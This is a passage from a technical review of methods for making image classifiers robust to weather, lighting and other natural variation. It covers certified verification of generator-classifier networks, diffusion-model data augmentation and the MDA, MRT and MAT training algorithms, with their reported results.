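4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = s · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function.

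The formula works because two Gaussian distributions with nearby centres overlap. If a share p of samples receive a given label when the distribution is centred on zero, that share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/s) after the centre moves by a distance t. It stays above one half as long as t is smaller than R.

With 10,000 votes and a 0.1 percent chance of error per image, even a unanimous vote only proves that p is at least 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2 times s. Wong and Kolter chose s = 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19 so that these limits would match their three test radii.

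| Noise level s | Corrupted | New corruptions | Certified, ε = 2.7 | Certified, ε = 3.9 | Certified, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7 percent in the last row equals that network's accuracy on clean images. It could be right, but that would mean every correctly classified image got a certificate at that radius, so it may also be a copying error.

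With the two lower noise levels, smoothing was about two points more accurate than latent adversarial training on the familiar corruptions but almost six points less accurate on the new ones. No certificate reached a radius of 10.2, and snow and fog lie beyond radius 5, so the reported figures support guarantees mainly for blur and compression.

The noise may be part of the problem. Wong and Kolter suggest that the highest noise level pushes codes towards the edge of the learned set, and they give the typical length of the noise as about 23. In about 500 dimensions, that is the typical length when s = 1. For s = 3.19 it would be about 71, far outside the ball of radius 28, so most of the votes would be on images that G was not trained to generate.

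For lighting, the smoothed network labelled 30.7 percent of pixels correctly on ordinary test images, 11 percentage points fewer than with latent adversarial training. It had certificates for 12.4 percent of pixels at the radius that covers half of the real lighting changes.

Moving the noise from pixels to codes also weakens the guarantee. With ordinary smoothing, adding noise to an altered image gives the same result as adding the alteration and the noise to the original, but a learned G lacks this property. The certificate covers votes centred on any nearby δ, starting from the clean image x. A camera in a snowstorm supplies only the snowy image, and applying G with random noise to that image adds new weather effects to the snow already there, so the vote a deployed system could take differs from the certified one.

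### Verifying the generator and classifier as one network

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, avoid the vote. Their group includes Robey, Hassani and Pappas. They feed the output of G directly into the classifier f and treat the two as a single network whose input is δ:

Q(δ) = f( G(x, δ) )

They then try to prove that Q gives the correct label for every δ within a chosen radius. Such a proof applies to the plain classifier, without noise, and holds with certainty.

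The last layer of G makes certification difficult. Image generators usually end with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1, but most verification tools only handle piecewise-linear functions. Each pixel value has its own sigmoid, so an MNIST generator has 784 of them and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072.

Tools that do accept sigmoids replace the curve with the region between two straight lines, called an abstraction. Suppose a sigmoid's input v lies between −2 and 2. At v = 0 the sigmoid equals exactly 0.5, but one standard choice of lines allows any value from 0.33 to 0.67. If the classifier is correct for everything the region allows, it is also correct for the real network. If not, the counterexample may rely on a pixel value of 0.4 at v = 0, which G can't produce.

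Earlier tools stopped there. Wu and colleagues use the false counterexample to improve the abstraction:

1. Try to prove the property on the current abstraction. If this works, stop with a proof.
2. If it fails, check the counterexample against the true sigmoids. If it satisfies them all, it is a real failure.
3. Otherwise, pick some of the sigmoids that it violates. For each, add a bound made of two straight segments that meet on the true curve at that input. In the example, a lower bound through the point (0, 0.5) rules out the value 0.4.
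4. Go back to step 1.

The first round adds at most 30 new bounds, and the limit doubles each round after that. More bounds make the region tighter but slow down the proof, and most sigmoids never need any. Adding finer bounds to every sigmoid from the start certified smaller radii.

To measure the gain, they took 100 correctly classified images and increased the radius in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or ran for more than 20 minutes. On sheared MNIST digits, across six combinations of generator and classifier, the average certified radius ranged from 0.080 to 0.104 with a single abstraction. It rose to 0.106 to 0.139 when the verifier also split the piecewise-linear parts into cases, and to 0.118 to 0.157 when refinement was added. Refinement increased the radius by 5 to 13 percent over case splitting and typically took about two minutes per image. It helped more on some ordinary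 norm-bounded problems, raising the number of verified images from 57 to 96 on one network.

They then applied the method to other kinds of variation, each with its own learned G. The classifiers had standard training.

| Variation | Certified, radius 0.1 | Certified, radius 0.2 | Certified, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 of 100 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
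| MNIST Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The images without a certificate include both real failures and cases where time ran out. The rows aren't directly comparable, because each G has its own latent space, so a radius of 0.2 may mean a slight change in brightness but a strong shear. Still, the sharp drops for geometric changes fit the earlier finding that standard networks handle them badly.

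In a last experiment, Wu and colleagues compared four training methods on sheared digits. One, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. Another, model-based data augmentation, comes from Robey and colleagues and trains on the output of G. The appendix lists ten gradient steps for the version used here, so it probably searched for difficult settings.

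| Training | Ordinary digits | Digits altered by G | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Norm-bounded (PGD) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Model-based training did better on every measure except ordinary accuracy, where it lost less than a point. As in the CIFAR-10 results, training and testing used the same kind of generated variation. The networks in the second and third rows had nearly the same accuracy on altered digits, but one had twice as many certificates as the other at radius 0.1, so accuracy on random variation is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove.

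### What a certificate covers

A deterministic certificate applies to one image x, one classifier, one G and one radius. It guarantees that the classifier correctly labels every image that G can produce from x within that radius. Several conditions must hold before this guarantee extends to real weather.

The first is that the radius is large enough. Wong and Kolter tied their radii to the codes of real altered images, whereas Wu and colleagues used the fixed values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If each of the eight numbers in Wu and colleagues' codes may vary by up to 0.5, the certified region contains only about 0.05 percent of random draws from the prior network's Gaussian. With a limit of 0.1, the share is less than two in a billion. The regions are clearly small, though these shares could understate the coverage of real alterations, whose codes may be closer to the centre than random draws are.

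G also has to produce the variation in question. Even on held-out pairs, the closest image in a learned set differs slightly from the real one, and the certificate covers only the image in the set. A verifier could narrow this gap by allowing a small norm-bounded change to G's output, but this would make the proof harder and wouldn't help with a kind of snow missing from the training pairs.

Wu and colleagues point out that when certification fails, a real counterexample can reveal a fault in either network. The classifier is wrong if the picture still looks like a 7, but if the picture has turned into a smudge, G is wrong and needs more training. They suggest that people inspect both the learned variation and the counterexamples, much as engineers keep revising a specification while they check a product against it.

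Finally, the certified networks are tiny by the standards of image recognition. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had two convolutional layers with three filters each, and Wu and colleagues say their method cannot handle popular architectures such as ResNet. Smoothing only requires running the classifier many times, so it scales to much larger networks. Wong and Kolter trained 28-layer networks for their CIFAR-10 experiments.

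### The shear benchmark in verification competitions

The sheared digits have become a shared test for verification tools. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark called "dist shift", proposed by the team behind Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues built on. Each problem joins a generator and an MNIST classifier into one network with 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. The network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed digit, so only the eight numbers of the code vary. The tool must prove that the label stays correct throughout a ball around the prior network's mean, or find a counterexample.

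A correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing is a bad strategy. The competition limits the total running time for each benchmark to six hours. Five of the seven tools entered this benchmark in 2023.

The benchmark returned the next year in the regular track, which required votes from at least half of the participating teams (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Six of the eight tools competed on it. NeVer2, one of the two that did not, accepts only networks built from ReLU layers, which are piecewise linear, so it cannot handle the benchmark's sigmoids.

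The competing tools are also no longer limited to the single abstraction that Wu and colleagues criticised. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in both years, could split only ReLU functions into cases. The 2023 version can also split general nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, so it has its own way of continuing after a first attempt fails.

Other benchmarks use the same construction for tasks besides classification. In one, a generator produces a camera view of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Another, introduced in 2024, joins an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables representing changes in the surroundings.

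## Diffusion and text-guided models as sources of variation

Each learned G described so far needed example images of the variation it had to produce, such as snowy photographs or before-and-after pairs. Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion have already learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures, including many of snow, fog and dusk. Such a model can serve as G without further training when it is given a real photograph and an instruction like "the same street in heavy snow".

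### Editing by adding noise and removing it

To edit a photograph, a diffusion model can start from a noisy version of it instead of from pure noise, a technique called SDEdit. In Stable Diffusion this takes four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph x into a smaller grid of numbers, Enc(x).
2. The software mixes in Gaussian noise η, but only part of the way, which gives a · Enc(x) + √(1 − a²) · η for some a between 0 and 1.
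3. The network removes the noise step by step, with the text prompt as an extra input each time.
4. A decoder turns the result back into a picture.

The nuisance parameter δ now consists of the prompt, the noise η, the edit strength (which sets a), and a guidance weight (which sets how strongly the prompt steers each step). An edit strength of 0 returns the photograph almost unchanged, while a strength of 1 removes all trace of it, so the output of G depends on the prompt and not on x. At strengths in between, the noise hides fine detail first, and the network redraws it. That may be fine for a street scene, but it is risky for a traffic sign whose class depends on a few small letters.

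This δ is much harder to search than the eight numbers that Robey and colleagues used. In Stable Diffusion, η alone has 16,384 numbers for a 512 × 512 pixel image. Prompts also have no natural scale, since the distance between "light snow" and "heavy snow" is undefined. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test set of generated images, addresses the lack of scale by making its shifts continuous, so researchers can look for the point at which a classifier starts to fail.

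In exchange, one diffusion model covers many kinds of variation, and adding another takes only a new text prompt. Robey showed that a variation model G can be reused on new datasets without retraining, but each kind of variation still needed its own trained G.

### ALIA: edits chosen by a language model

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, leave even the sentences to software. Their method, ALIA, works as follows:

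1. A captioning model describes every training image.
2. GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, such as a forest in the dark, that don't depend on the class.
3. Stable Diffusion edits the training images to match each description, with the class name added to the prompt.
4. Two filters remove failed edits.
5. A random sample of the remaining edits joins the training set, which grows by 20 to 100 percent.

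One filter uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches text. For a bird dataset, the filter discards any edit that matches "a photo of a bird" less well than alternatives such as "a photo of geometric shapes". This catches edits that fail completely, but it often misses edits that change the bird's species.

The other filter uses a classifier f trained on the original images. For each class y, a threshold t_y records the average confidence that f has in the correct label on training images of that class. If f assigns an edited image to class ŷ, the filter discards the image when

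confidence of f in ŷ ≥ t_ŷ

Suppose the threshold for zebras is 0.9. If f classifies an edited zebra image as a zebra with confidence 0.95, the filter removes it because the edit probably changed very little. If f classifies the image as cattle with high confidence, the filter removes it because the edit probably distorted the animal too much. The filter keeps only images that f classifies with low confidence.

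This rule conflicts with worst-case training. If f confidently mistakes an intact zebra for cattle because the background is unfamiliar, the image has a very high loss, so a search over δ would select it. The filter removes it because confidence alone can't distinguish the classifier's mistakes from the editor's.

Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on three datasets. iWildCam contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and the subset they used has seven classes and two test locations absent from the training set. CUB contains pictures of 200 bird species. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training set, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is in a forest, while in the test set both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier, averaged over three runs.

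| Dataset | Edits from a hand-written prompt | Edits from ALIA's prompts | ALIA's prompts and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam subset | 79.9% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| CUB | 71.0% | 71.3% | 72.7% |
| Waterbirds | 63.6% | 70.2% | 71.4% |

On iWildCam, they report a 17 percent improvement over training on the original images alone. Filtering the edits added 1 to 2.5 points, a smaller effect than the choice of editor. Accuracy on iWildCam fell to 76.2 percent when they replaced SDEdit with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that takes instructions such as "put the animals in the forest". InstructPix2Pix's edits often looked airbrushed or erased much of the picture. On Waterbirds, SDEdit did worse than InstructPix2Pix, and it corrupted or removed the birds. Anyone using the method therefore has to look at the edits first.

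Edit strength matters about as much. A run on iWildCam with weak edits reached only 76.1 percent. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that strong edits work better as long as the filters remove the failed ones. However, the paper gives two different values for the edit strength in its best run.

On CUB, accuracy rose as the researchers added edited images, up to about 1,000, a fifth of the original training set, and then declined as they added more. Images generated from text alone lowered accuracy almost immediately.

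ALIA's published gains have also shrunk. After an outside user found a bug in how the code saved trained networks, Dunlap and colleagues reran their experiments and reported that ordinary augmentation now beat ALIA on CUB. They also replaced an aircraft dataset with Waterbirds. The claimed advantage over ordinary augmentation and text-only generation is up to 7 percent in the corrected paper, but the abstract on the project page still has the earlier figure of up to 15 percent.

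ALIA makes all its edits before training and does not look for hard variation. An obvious reason is the time editing takes. Making two edits for each of the 6,052 iWildCam training images took seven hours, or about two seconds per edit. Worst-of-ten training would draw ten new edits of every image in each pass through the data, so 100 passes would take almost five months at that rate.

### Unintended changes in generated images

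A text prompt can change parts of an image that it doesn't mention. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate photographs of a plate in the grass, and a classifier trained on ImageNet got 2 percent of them right. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, but nearly all the generated ones were empty. When the researchers generated plates that looked like ImageNet's, accuracy was 75 percent in the grass and 90 percent without the grass. The grass therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points, and most of the apparent failure came from the missing food.

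To get matching plates they used textual inversion, which adds a new word to the diffusion model's vocabulary. The model's weights stay fixed. The software adjusts only the list of numbers v that stands for the new word, so that the model becomes better at removing noise from the training images of one class:

min over v of E[ ‖η − η̂(noisy image, v)‖² ]

Here η is the noise added to an image and η̂ is the network's estimate of it. Vendrow and colleagues learned one such word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A prompt can then combine the word for plates with "in the grass". *CNS-Bench* uses the same technique because plain Stable Diffusion images differ enough from ImageNet to lower classification accuracy significantly, even without an added shift.

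They also filter the results with CLIP, scoring each image against one caption that names only the object and another that names only the shift. In a user study, people found the requested object and the requested shift more often in filtered images than in unfiltered ones.

Another way to limit side effects is to change one thing in a photograph and keep the rest nearly the same. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) does this to test classifiers. A language model rewrites the caption of a test image, changing only the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the style of picture. The software drops any rewrite too similar in meaning to the correct label, so "dog" can't become "cat" when the label is "dog". It then finds settings that make the diffusion model reproduce the original photograph almost exactly, and runs the model again with the new caption. In one illustration,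 a classifier identified a howler monkey among green leaves with 98 percent confidence, but switched to "gorilla" when the leaves were changed to orange.

LANCE checks each edit by comparing directions. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers in the same space, E(·), so the change in the picture should point the same way as the change in the text:

cosine of the angle between E(x) − E(x′) and E(caption) − E(new caption)

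A low value means that the picture changed in some way not described in the text. The published formula presumably contains an error, because it subtracts this cosine from one and then keeps the images with high scores, which would select the worst edits. The generated image must also match the new caption better than the old one. Prabhu and colleagues built LANCE to find weaknesses and didn't train on its images, but the same checks would suit a training set.

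Keeping the object's own pixels is a more drastic safeguard. Rahat (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI*, describes a method that cuts out the subject of a photograph and generates a new background for it. The developers report accuracy gains over baseline models of 15.6 percent on familiar data and 23.5 percent on shifted data. However, the method misses a good deal of natural variation, such as snow that falls in front of a sign or sticks to it, because that would change the sign's pixels.

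### Searching a diffusion model for hard variation

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, come closer to the objective of model-based training. They search for prompts that make a given classifier fail, and then train it on the resulting images. Words are hard to search by gradient, so they search over c, the numbers that stand for five or ten invented words:

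max over c of E[ ℓ(G(x, c, η), y; w) ]

The average is over training examples and the noise η. Each step of the search generates images, computes the classifier's loss and backpropagates it through the whole denoising process. This takes a lot of computation, which Yeo and colleagues list as a limitation. They use only five denoising steps during the search because they found this more stable.

Here the maximum is outside the average, whereas the model-based objective has it inside, with a separate δ for each image. Searching separately for each image always gives at least as high a loss. If a classifier fails on one animal in fog and on another in glare, a search per image can find both conditions, but a search for a single prompt can only pick the one that raises the average loss more. Yeo and colleagues partly make up for this by running the search several times to get several prompts.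 An advantage of their approach is that they can reuse each prompt for as many images as they like.

Searching for prompts can also make the labels wrong. For animal pictures, the generator keeps the pixels of the animal and repaints everything else. Prompts optimised to maximise the ordinary loss made it paint an elephant next to a giraffe in an image still labelled "giraffe". Yeo and colleagues therefore optimised the prompts to make the classifier as unsure as possible, with its probability spread evenly over the seven classes. A clearly visible elephant would make the classifier confident in "elephant", so this objective discourages adding one. Other safeguards are to start from a noisy version of the original photograph and to stop the search once the loss reaches a set level.

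Most conditions that cause a classifier to make errors will never occur where it is deployed. The objective therefore has another term that uses CLIP to pull the prompts towards a target, which can be a phrase such as "fog" or a small set of unlabelled photographs. Yeo and colleagues call the results guided adversarial prompts. For iWildCam, they used 64 unlabelled images from each of four groups (day and night at each of the two test locations) and added 2,224 generated images to the training set. The other network in the table, a vision transformer, has a different architecture from ResNet-50.

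| Prompts used for the added images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed phrase, no search | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Searched against ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| Searched against the transformer | 83.9% | 77.2% |

ResNet-50 gains about 11 points, though some of it must come from the images of the test locations. Yeo and colleagues conclude that each network learns most from images made for it. That is clearly true of the transformer, which did slightly worse with images made for ResNet-50 than with the fixed phrase. But ResNet-50 did equally well with either set, so tailoring images to its weaknesses can't have mattered much.

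These experiments also come close to an independent test of ALIA, since Yeo and colleagues ran its prompts on the same task. Guided adversarial prompts did better than ALIA's at every amount of added data. When the researchers added fewer images, accuracy fell by 9 percent with ALIA's prompts and by 1 to 3 percent with prompts found by search. At the full 2,224 images, however, the 84.0 percent accuracy is no better than the 84.9 percent that Dunlap and colleagues had published for ALIA with its filters. The search seems to reduce the number of images needed more than it raises the final accuracy.

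On Waterbirds, an unguided search found strange styles that caused misclassifications but looked nothing like the test images, and with larger amounts of added data it did worse than the plain prompt "nature". With guidance, the search tended to produce waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the two combinations the training set lacks.

Norm-bounded adversarial training recomputes its attack at every step because the network keeps changing. Yeo and colleagues tried something similar with a depth-estimation network, running eight rounds of searching for prompts, generating images and training. This worked about as well as a single round with the same total number of prompts and images. That is convenient, given how much computation the process takes, but it also suggests that the images helped mainly through their variety and less by targeting the network's current weaknesses.

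Later methods move the search to other parts of the diffusion model. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) trains a classifier on generated images only. When accuracy stops improving, the method generates new images and steers the sampling towards those for which the current classifier's predictions are uncertain. A coefficient ω sets the strength of this steering, and ω = 0 gives ordinary sampling. No original photograph fixes the label, so the method would treat an image of an animal halfway between a cat and a dog as a valuable example.

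*PAPT++* (2026) addresses that risk. It first generates reference images for each class, then uses the classifier to guide the generator towards variations with a high risk of error. The reference images limit how far the content can drift. The method is intended for classifiers that are trained on only one domain and have to work in others.

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, go further and search over the parameters θ of the generative model itself:

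min over w, max over θ of E over x from p_θ of ℓ(x, y; w)

In Wen and Yang's method, the adversary chooses a whole distribution p_θ instead of a single bad image or prompt, and that distribution has to stay consistent with the original data. This suits settings where the overall mix of conditions changes but no single image is extreme. Wen and Yang prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement. They report better accuracy on shifted data with a diffusion model as p_θ, though these results come from their own experiments.

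### Re-rendering scenes for driving and robots

A driving system has to estimate how far away each surface is and where each vehicle begins and ends, so it needs more than one label per picture. If an edit moves a parked car by half a metre, the label "street" is still correct but the distance labels are wrong.

ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion, makes the generator follow a depth map or a set of outlines as well as a prompt. It can then redraw a recorded street as a night scene with everything in its place. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer models extend this control to video, so developers can re-render recorded or simulated drives and robot tasks in other weather and light. In video, the variation must also stay consistent over time. If the snow on a kerb changes shape from frame to frame, a system that tracks motion may learn from movement that real snow would not make.

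However convincing generated footage looks, showing that it improves a system trained on it takes a test on images from outside the generator. Yeo and colleagues ran such a test in their depth experiments, although on rooms rather than roads. They took a network that estimates the distance to every point in an indoor photograph and trained it further on images generated from the same depth maps. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 100. The two middle columns show the error on ordinary test photographs altered with the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and with a version that takes the room's geometry into account. Replica is another indoor dataset.

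| Added images | Unaltered | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Searched prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Searched, starting from the photograph | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |

The best version cuts the error by 15 percent on the common corruptions and by 19 percent on the 3D ones, but raises it by 10 percent on unaltered photographs. On the 3D corruptions and on Replica, random prompts helped nearly as much as searched ones. On the common corruptions, searched prompts gave a clear improvement and random prompts gave none.

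Steering the images towards a named condition worked for only some conditions. The prompt "fog" alone produced mild fog, and the search made it thicker. But the generator couldn't produce sensor noise, because "noise" is an ambiguous word and the unlabelled examples shared features other than the noise.

Yeo and colleagues also tried to generate images from outlines of objects, the labels that matter most for finding vehicles and pedestrians. They used an early version of ControlNet, which followed the outlines too loosely for the images to be useful. Later versions may be more accurate. Weather can also make correct labels harder to define. A wet road reflects headlights and whole cars, and a detector that learned to treat each reflection as a vehicle would be dangerous.

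### Generated images and retrieved ones

Stable Diffusion learned what snow looks like from photographs on the web, so an alternative to generating training images is to search the web for real photographs of the right object in snow. These photographs don't have the overly smooth textures or distorted lettering that generated images can have, and retrieving them takes far less computation than generating new ones. Burg and colleagues in 2023 and Geng and colleagues in 2024 tested this alternative and reported that retrieved real images can match or beat generated ones as training data.

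The usual reply is that the right photograph often doesn't exist or can't be found. Vendrow and colleagues compared their generated images with results from the Bing search engine and from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. They looked for ImageNet classes at night, in snow, on a beach, in blue or as a sketch. People recruited online marked which images showed the right object and which showed the right condition. The generated images did better than Bing's on every condition. The LAION images showed the condition about as often as the generated ones, but more of them lacked the object. This comparison tests whether images fit a description, so it doesn't show which images make a better training set.

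Dunlap and colleagues compared training on ALIA's edits with training on additional real images, which were held out from the same datasets rather than found on the web. The real images did better on CUB and Waterbirds. The edits did better on iWildCam, but the comparison was uneven because the added real photographs came from cameras at other new locations, while ALIA's descriptions came from empty frames recorded at the two test locations. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this helped ALIA.

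For common objects in common conditions, retrieval is the baseline that a generator has to beat. Editing is easier to justify when the class is hard to find by keyword, such as a rare antelope seen through a particular kind of camera. Editing can also show the same object under many conditions, which retrieval can't. Worst-case training needs this because it compares versions of one image and picks the hardest. A search engine returns different animals in different places, so a high loss may come from the animal or the place rather than the weather.

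### Diffusion models in norm-bounded training

Diffusion models also play a large role in ordinary adversarial training, though not as G. They generate more images of the usual kind, without changing the weather or light, and PGD then perturbs their pixels within a norm ball. The extra images are meant to reduce overfitting, since robustness on test images tends to decline during long adversarial training even while the training loss keeps falling.

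Generated images can make adversarial training considerably more effective. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training without generated images reached 55.3 percent accuracy. Another network of similar design reached 63.4 percent with a million generated images, and 67.3 percent with 20 million and much longer training. A vision transformer trained with 50 million reached 71.3 percent.

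Their own contribution is to use the inside of the diffusion model as well as its pictures. While a diffusion network removes noise from an image, its middle layers contain a description of that image, h_diff. Training adds a term that pulls the classifier's description h of the attacked image towards it:

total loss = adversarial loss − λ · cos( P(h), h_diff )

P is a small network that translates between the two descriptions, and λ is 1.2. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the extra term raised accuracy under attack from 71.3 to 72.0 percent and accuracy on clean images from 94.4 to 95.1 percent. Without generated images, the gain was larger, from 55.3 to 57.7 percent under attack and from 84.6 to 89.2 percent on clean images. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack rose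 by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

The diffusion model's useful descriptions seem to come from learning to restore images, not just from seeing noisy ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 63.4 percent with no extra training term and 64.1 percent with a term based on the diffusion model. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images, accuracy was only 62.6 percent.

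The main results cover clean images and norm-bounded attacks, so they don't show whether these networks are more robust to fog or snow. Training could in principle combine the two uses of diffusion models, with edited photographs as extra training images and diffusion features as an extra target.

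## The training algorithms: random variation, worst of several draws, and gradient search

Training requires choosing which settings δ to use, whether G is a formula, a MUNIT translation or a diffusion model. The model-based objective uses the worst δ in Δ for every image, but no practical method finds that exactly for a neural network. Robey and colleagues therefore offer three approximations. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) uses random settings. Model-based robust training (MRT) tries several random settings and keeps the hardest. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient towards a hard setting.

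### The three procedures

Each algorithm needs a labelled training set, a finished G with its nuisance space Δ, starting weights w for the classifier, a number λ between 0 and 1, and a whole number k. G doesn't change while the classifier trains. The number λ sets how much the loss on the original images counts, and if it is 0, the classifier trains only on images from G. The 2020 experiments use λ = 1.

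MDA does the following for each batch of images:

1. For every image x, draw k settings at random from Δ.
2. Generate the k altered images G(x, δ).
3. Add up the losses on all the altered images, plus λ times the losses on the originals.
4. Move w a small step against the gradient of this sum.

In MDA, k is the number of altered images added for each original, usually 3. Because the sum isn't divided by k, a larger k also reduces the originals' weight. With λ = 1, an original has a quarter of the weight at k = 3 and about 2 percent at k = 50.

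MRT, as the 2020 paper prints it, has an extra selection step:

1. Draw one random setting for each image in the batch.
2. Generate the altered images and add up their losses over the batch.
3. If this total is the highest so far, keep the whole set of settings.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until k rounds are complete.
5. Add the losses on the images from the kept set to λ times the losses on the originals, and update w.

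In MRT, k is the number of tries, usually 10, and only one altered version of each image reaches the update.

MAT replaces the random tries with a search:

1. Set δ = 0 for every image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on G(x, δ) with respect to δ.
3. Replace δ with Π(δ + α · gradient), where α is the step size and Π moves any point outside Δ back to the nearest point in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are complete.
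5. Update w as in MRT, using the final settings.

In MAT, k is the number of gradient steps, again usually 10. Only MAT needs a differentiable G, because step 2 passes the gradient back through the classifier and then through G. MDA and MRT only run G forwards, so G can also be a rendering program that doesn't provide gradients.

MAT is similar to PGD, but it searches over δ instead of pixel changes and always starts from zero instead of a random point. It also uses the gradient itself, not only its sign. Because the gradient is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the right answer, ten steps may hardly change δ for those images.

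### Choosing the worst draw for each image or for the whole batch

Step 3 of MRT compares totals over the batch, which isn't the same as finding the worst draw for each image. An invented example with two images and three draws shows the difference:

| Loss | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Image 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

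Choosing the worst draw for each image gives a total loss of 2.9. The printed version of MRT instead compares the total losses of the three draws (1.6, 1.7 and 1.3) and keeps the second. Its total is only slightly above the average of 1.53, and the network trains on the easiest version of image 2.

The gap between selecting by image and selecting by batch should widen as batches grow, because hard draws for some images offset easy draws for others, leaving the batch totals nearly equal. Suppose the losses for each image follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The highest of ten draws then averages about 1.54s above the mean. The 2020 experiments used batches of 64 images, or 32 for ImageNet. The total loss for a batch of 64 has a standard deviation of 8s, so the highest of ten totals averages about 12.3s above the mean, or 0.19s per image. Selecting by batch therefore gains only an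 eighth as much as selecting by image, and MRT becomes close to random augmentation with one draw. This is an inference from the printed procedure, not a measured result.

MAT doesn't have this problem, even though its pseudocode also sums the losses over the batch. Each δ affects only the loss on its own image, so the gradient of the sum gives each image its own direction.

The paper describes MRT inconsistently. Its prose describes drawing several settings for each labelled image and keeping the one with the highest loss, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations. The public code may follow either version. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which compares these algorithms on traffic signs, describes MRT as selecting the worst of k draws for each image. Results reported for MRT may therefore come from two different procedures.

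The published scores don't show which version the 2020 experiments used. MRT and MDA came within three points of each other on all 16 shifts for which Robey and colleagues report both, while MAT differed from MRT by as much as 19 points. One would expect near-ties between MRT and MDA if MRT amounted to random augmentation. But Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also found near-ties between the two, so selecting draws image by image may make little difference either.

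### The effect of k

Robey and colleagues tried five values of k on SVHN house numbers, training on dark photographs and testing on bright ones:

| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 82.5% | 76.3% |

More draws helped MRT slightly and hurt MDA slightly. MAT did best with a single gradient step. It scored about six points lower with 5, 10 or 50 steps, but only two points lower with 20.

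At k = 1, MRT and MDA are the same procedure because both train on the original and one random variation. Their scores still differ by half a point, which must be due to chance. The changes of one or two points for MRT and MDA are only a few times larger than that, and the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs. The drop for MAT is probably real, but the partial recovery at 20 steps suggests that its results vary a good deal.

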